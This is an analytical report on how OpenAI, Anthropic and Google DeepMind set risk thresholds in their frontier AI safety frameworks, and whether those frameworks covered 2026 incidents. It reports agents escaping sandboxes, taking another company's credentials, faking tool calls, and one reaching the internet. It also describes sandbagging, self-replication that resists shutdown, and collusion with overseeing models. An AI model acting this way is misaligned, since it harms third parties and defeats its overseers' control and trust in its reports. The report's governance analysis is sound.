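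The criteria require a risk to be ready for a threshold as well as large, so a risk can be left off the list without anyone having concluded that it is small. Collusion between pricing agents would probably fail the criteria, because the harm builds up slowly and courts can order refunds. The gradual loss of staff's ability to check an agent's work would fail because there is no good test for it. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, partly because it thought many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole.

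Abilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm go into Research Categories. The 2025 edition has five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction
- sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown
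- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving people or colluding with the models that oversee it
- nuclear and radiological weapons work

OpenAI's duties depend on a risk's class and, for Tracked Categories, on the model's capability level. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" if it creates a new route to severe harm that has no ready precedent.

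| Status of the risk | What OpenAI undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| Research Category | Work out how the harm could happen, develop tests, and publish summaries where feasible |
| Tracked Category, below High | Test each model the framework covers and prepare safeguards |
| Tracked Category, High | Have sufficient safeguards before release and security controls during development |
| Tracked Category, Critical | Have sufficient safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified what they are |

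OpenAI plans to address long-range autonomy, a Research Category, by requiring a written report on safeguards against a misaligned model whenever a model is High in any tracked ability. But OpenAI has set no level of long-range autonomy that would trigger more work, and no deadline for deciding whether to track the category.

The framework allows for lead time in two places. OpenAI promises to begin work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. The High level for self-improvement also serves partly as an early warning. It applies when a model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. By that point, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety and security that it will need by the time a model reaches Critical.

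The public edition of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework. Six weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working out how to codify its new practices. These include safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes a safety review before each new stage of a model's life and a ban on live internet access during frontier training. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new edition by then, so some of its strictest rules were in blog posts rather than in the framework.

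### Whether the framework covered the 2026 breaches

There is a good case that the framework covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI warns in the framework that a model with that ability and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitoring, which would weaken its control over every other risk. It therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before it deploys a High model internally on a large scale. The agents did escape their sandboxes, and the faked tool calls in some of their transcripts resemble the behavior covered by the Research Category on undermining safeguards. On this reading, OpenAI foresaw the risk but failed to apply its own measures.

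The first argument against is that the agents were taking a security test, OpenAI had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse hacking requests, and most ran on a research model that it never planned to release. The Preparedness Framework ties most duties to release, and it isn't obvious that a test counts as "deployment". None of its categories mentions hundreds of agents organising themselves. In an August statement, OpenAI called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

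The framework seems to have covered the ability, but it is less clear that it covered the situation. Tens of thousands of agents is a large scale by any ordinary standard, so the dispute is over the word "deployment", which was left undefined. OpenAI has since adopted a clearer trigger that doesn't depend on that word. It now requires monitoring in all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol.

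Another OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, fits the breach better. OpenAI wrote it to meet specific regulatory obligations, and it includes loss of control among its risks. Its definition of loss of control covers a model that evades its developer's controls, and conduct that would count as theft if a person did it. Agents that broke out of a sandbox and took another company's credentials come close to both.

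Anthropic's three break-ins are harder to place in its own policy, because none of the policy's thresholds is about cybersecurity. The closest threshold covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, specifically sabotage that would irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. A break-in caused by a badly configured test is far less serious than that.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave for later

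Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did, which meant pausing if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

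Anthropic's reason is that the public faces the combined risk from all developers, so a careful company that pauses may only hand the lead to careless ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%. If one developer pauses, the total falls to 7.8%. But if its customers and staff move to a rival that then grows too fast, and the rival's chance rises from 2% to 5%, the total rises to 10.6%. In this example, the pause reduces the total risk unless the rival's chance roughly doubles. Anthropic gives no such numbers and acknowledges that the situation it fears hasn't yet arisen.

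Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls public but not "hard commitments". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than promises the company wouldn't keep. It adds that the net effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how its rivals react. That is fair, but a goal is a weaker guide to timing than a promise, because a team that misses a goal has to explain itself rather than stop, as the old policy would have required if it had missed a safeguard.

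Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned systems, and one concerns AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. For now, Anthropic tests for the last one only in AI research, partly because that field is easier to assess than energy, robotics or weapons, and partly because faster AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. It is putting off the other fields in the hope that this one measurement will give early warning of several risks.

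Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* divides severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact and no single one is at fault, so they would include much of what earlier sections called conflict and collusion. Retraining one company's model wouldn't remove these risks. That gives a paper about one developer's technical work some reason to set them aside, but it means someone else has to address them.

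None of these three documents sets a threshold for interaction between agents from different developers. OpenAI's framework mentions collusion with overseeing models, and since the breach the company has had teams of its strongest models try to contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. Both apply to agents under OpenAI's control. An airline's agent built on Claude and a travel agency's agent built on GPT could raise fares together without either developer breaking a promise in its policy.

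This gap exists partly because these thresholds apply to one model at a time, and no developer can test every combination of agents. A threshold based on use might work better, and Anthropic's table already allows for "capability or usage" thresholds. A developer could promise extra monitoring whenever more than, say, 1,000 of its agents can write to the same service. When agents come from different developers, the marketplace or bank they all connect to would be better placed to count them.

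### Seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI's cyber threshold is a rare case in which outsiders can compare the speed of a risk with the speed of the defence.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | News that OpenAI is planning as though new models could be High |
| February 2026 | OpenAI releases the first model it treats as High |
| 7 August | OpenAI can't rule out that Astra is Critical, and adds monitoring |
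| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | OpenAI declares Astra Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

In *OpenAI* (2025), Coulton reported for Bloomberg on the December planning. OpenAI made the declaration in *Path to Astra* (2026) and reported the release in its *Safety overview* (2026).

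About seven months passed between the first High model and the declaration that Astra was Critical. Faisal reports that the length of tasks agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, so it would have grown nearly fourfold in that time. Both ends of the interval are uncertain, because OpenAI was treating new models as High before it had firm proof, and Astra must have had its abilities for some time before the testers finished.

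Few developers publish how long a safeguard takes to build, but some lead times are visible. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July and had much wider monitoring in place about four weeks later, by 18 August. Stronger isolation took longer. A significant number of Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August while engineers moved them to the new system. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a longer project. In February 2026 the company set a goal of developing an in-house method that finds ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme. It met the goal on 6 October, seven and a half months later and nearly three months ahead of its target.

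| Lead time of the safeguard | If work had started with the first High model in February | If work had started on 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months early | A few days late |
| 3 months | 4 months early | About 2 months late |
| 7½ months | About 2 weeks late | Nearly 7 months late |
| 12 months | 5 months late | About 11 months late |

A safeguard is "late" here if it was not ready by the declaration on 1 September. One that takes a year should have been under way by September 2025, before OpenAI treated any model as High. The lower threshold therefore gives enough warning for monitoring and some security work, but not for slow research projects, which need an earlier trigger or should start without waiting for one.

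Monitoring is the most frustrating case, because OpenAI could have extended it quickly and it would probably have helped. When OpenAI replayed the July records, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI already monitored other work, so it could have covered these tests at any time since February. One likely reason it left gaps is that monitoring takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of what it uses to run the monitored models.

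It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. The 2025 framework required it to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It had not yet specified any, and had 16 months to do so before August 2026. OpenAI then paused some training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and declared Astra Critical only when it also believed the safeguards were sufficient. On a strict reading, development should have stopped on 7 August. OpenAI could reply that its tests hadn't yet settled whether Astra was Critical and that it had tightened controls in the meantime, which is roughly what the framework calls for when a model is *forecast* to become Critical.

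### Risks without a good test, and tests that run out

A threshold needs a measurement, so a risk that nobody can measure may not get a threshold, however large it is. This problem affects multi-agent failures more than most risks, because researchers are still working out what to test. OpenAI funds the missing tests through its Research Categories, which is sensible, but a category with no deadline can remain a research topic while the risk grows. The company would be less tempted to wait if, by a fixed date, it had to either set a threshold or publish its reasons for not doing so.

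Anthropic relies less on fixed tests and more on a strong argument that a system is safe, though it admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. This approach lets it deal with misalignment, for which no single test exists. But failure is harder to see than with a fixed test, where anyone can check whether a model scored above 80%, because honest experts may disagree about whether an argument is strong.

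Some thresholds remain uncertain even when they are defined with numbers. In February, Anthropic's threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, Anthropic had revised the threshold so that it would be met if models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress had doubled, plausibly because of automation, in a way likely to lead to still faster progress. METR later estimated Anthropic's speed-up, on a somewhat different measure, at 1.3 to 3 times, so the company could be well short of the threshold or far past it. The revision may well have improved the definition, but a company that can change a threshold while approaching it needs to explain each change publicly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does have sections on the new thresholds.

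Tests can also become less informative as models improve. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows that a model has passed the level but not by how much, and OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI built a replacement from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Because the new test has only 20 items, a model that solved 10 of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

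OpenAI didn't rely on the score alone. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. Tests like this don't stop being informative in the same way, because the targets are real and keep changing, but they are slow and need scarce specialists. Another good response to a test that is no longer informative is to take precautions while the risk is uncertain. OpenAI added monitoring in August because it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. A rule like this puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a model is safe.

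### Companies as their own judges

A group of OpenAI's leaders advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Senior management can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. All of them work for or govern a company that earns money from releasing models. When the 2025 framework came out, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before, but OpenAI said the team remains (both relayed in Ana Maria Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

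In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine models' inner workings during training.

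The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have far less than the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Apollo has six people for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. OpenAI can remove confidential material from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The most important limit for thresholds is that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so although they may discover a dangerous tendency that the company missed, they won't tell the public whether it stopped work when it had promised to.

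Anthropic has given part of this job to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. According to Anthropic, the trust has been able to request outside review of Risk Reports since April 2026, and any reviewer has needed its approval. This makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer, although the trust is still part of the company's own governance.

Legal duties are harder to escape than a company's own framework, because the company can't drop them by publishing a new version. According to GovAI, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and these frameworks helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state can now enforce what used to be a voluntary promise, but the company still decides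 much of what the framework says. This gives developers a reason to keep their thresholds vague, since it's harder to show that a vague threshold was broken. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court may therefore examine OpenAI's conduct more closely than the invited evaluators can.

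### Pressure from rivals

OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions prevent OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards in secret, but if the rival has almost none, OpenAI could cut most of its own and still meet the last condition.

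The record of 2026 is better than this clause might suggest. Besides the two-week pause in the summer, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in September, after an agent reached the internet through a misconfigured network, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of staff to security and monitoring. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. Companies can evidently pause for days or weeks despite competition, but none has yet tried a pause long enough to develop a safeguard that takes a year.

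Shared thresholds would make longer pauses less damaging to each developer, because everyone would have to stop at the same point. OpenAI proposed such thresholds in late 2026, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI suggests measuring ability with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

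InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges two weaknesses in perplexity as a measure. Its values are hard to compare between laboratories, and they don't reflect improvements from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI's published values come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Perplexity also describes a single model, so a shared threshold based on it could miss a danger that appears only when a thousand copies of the model work together.
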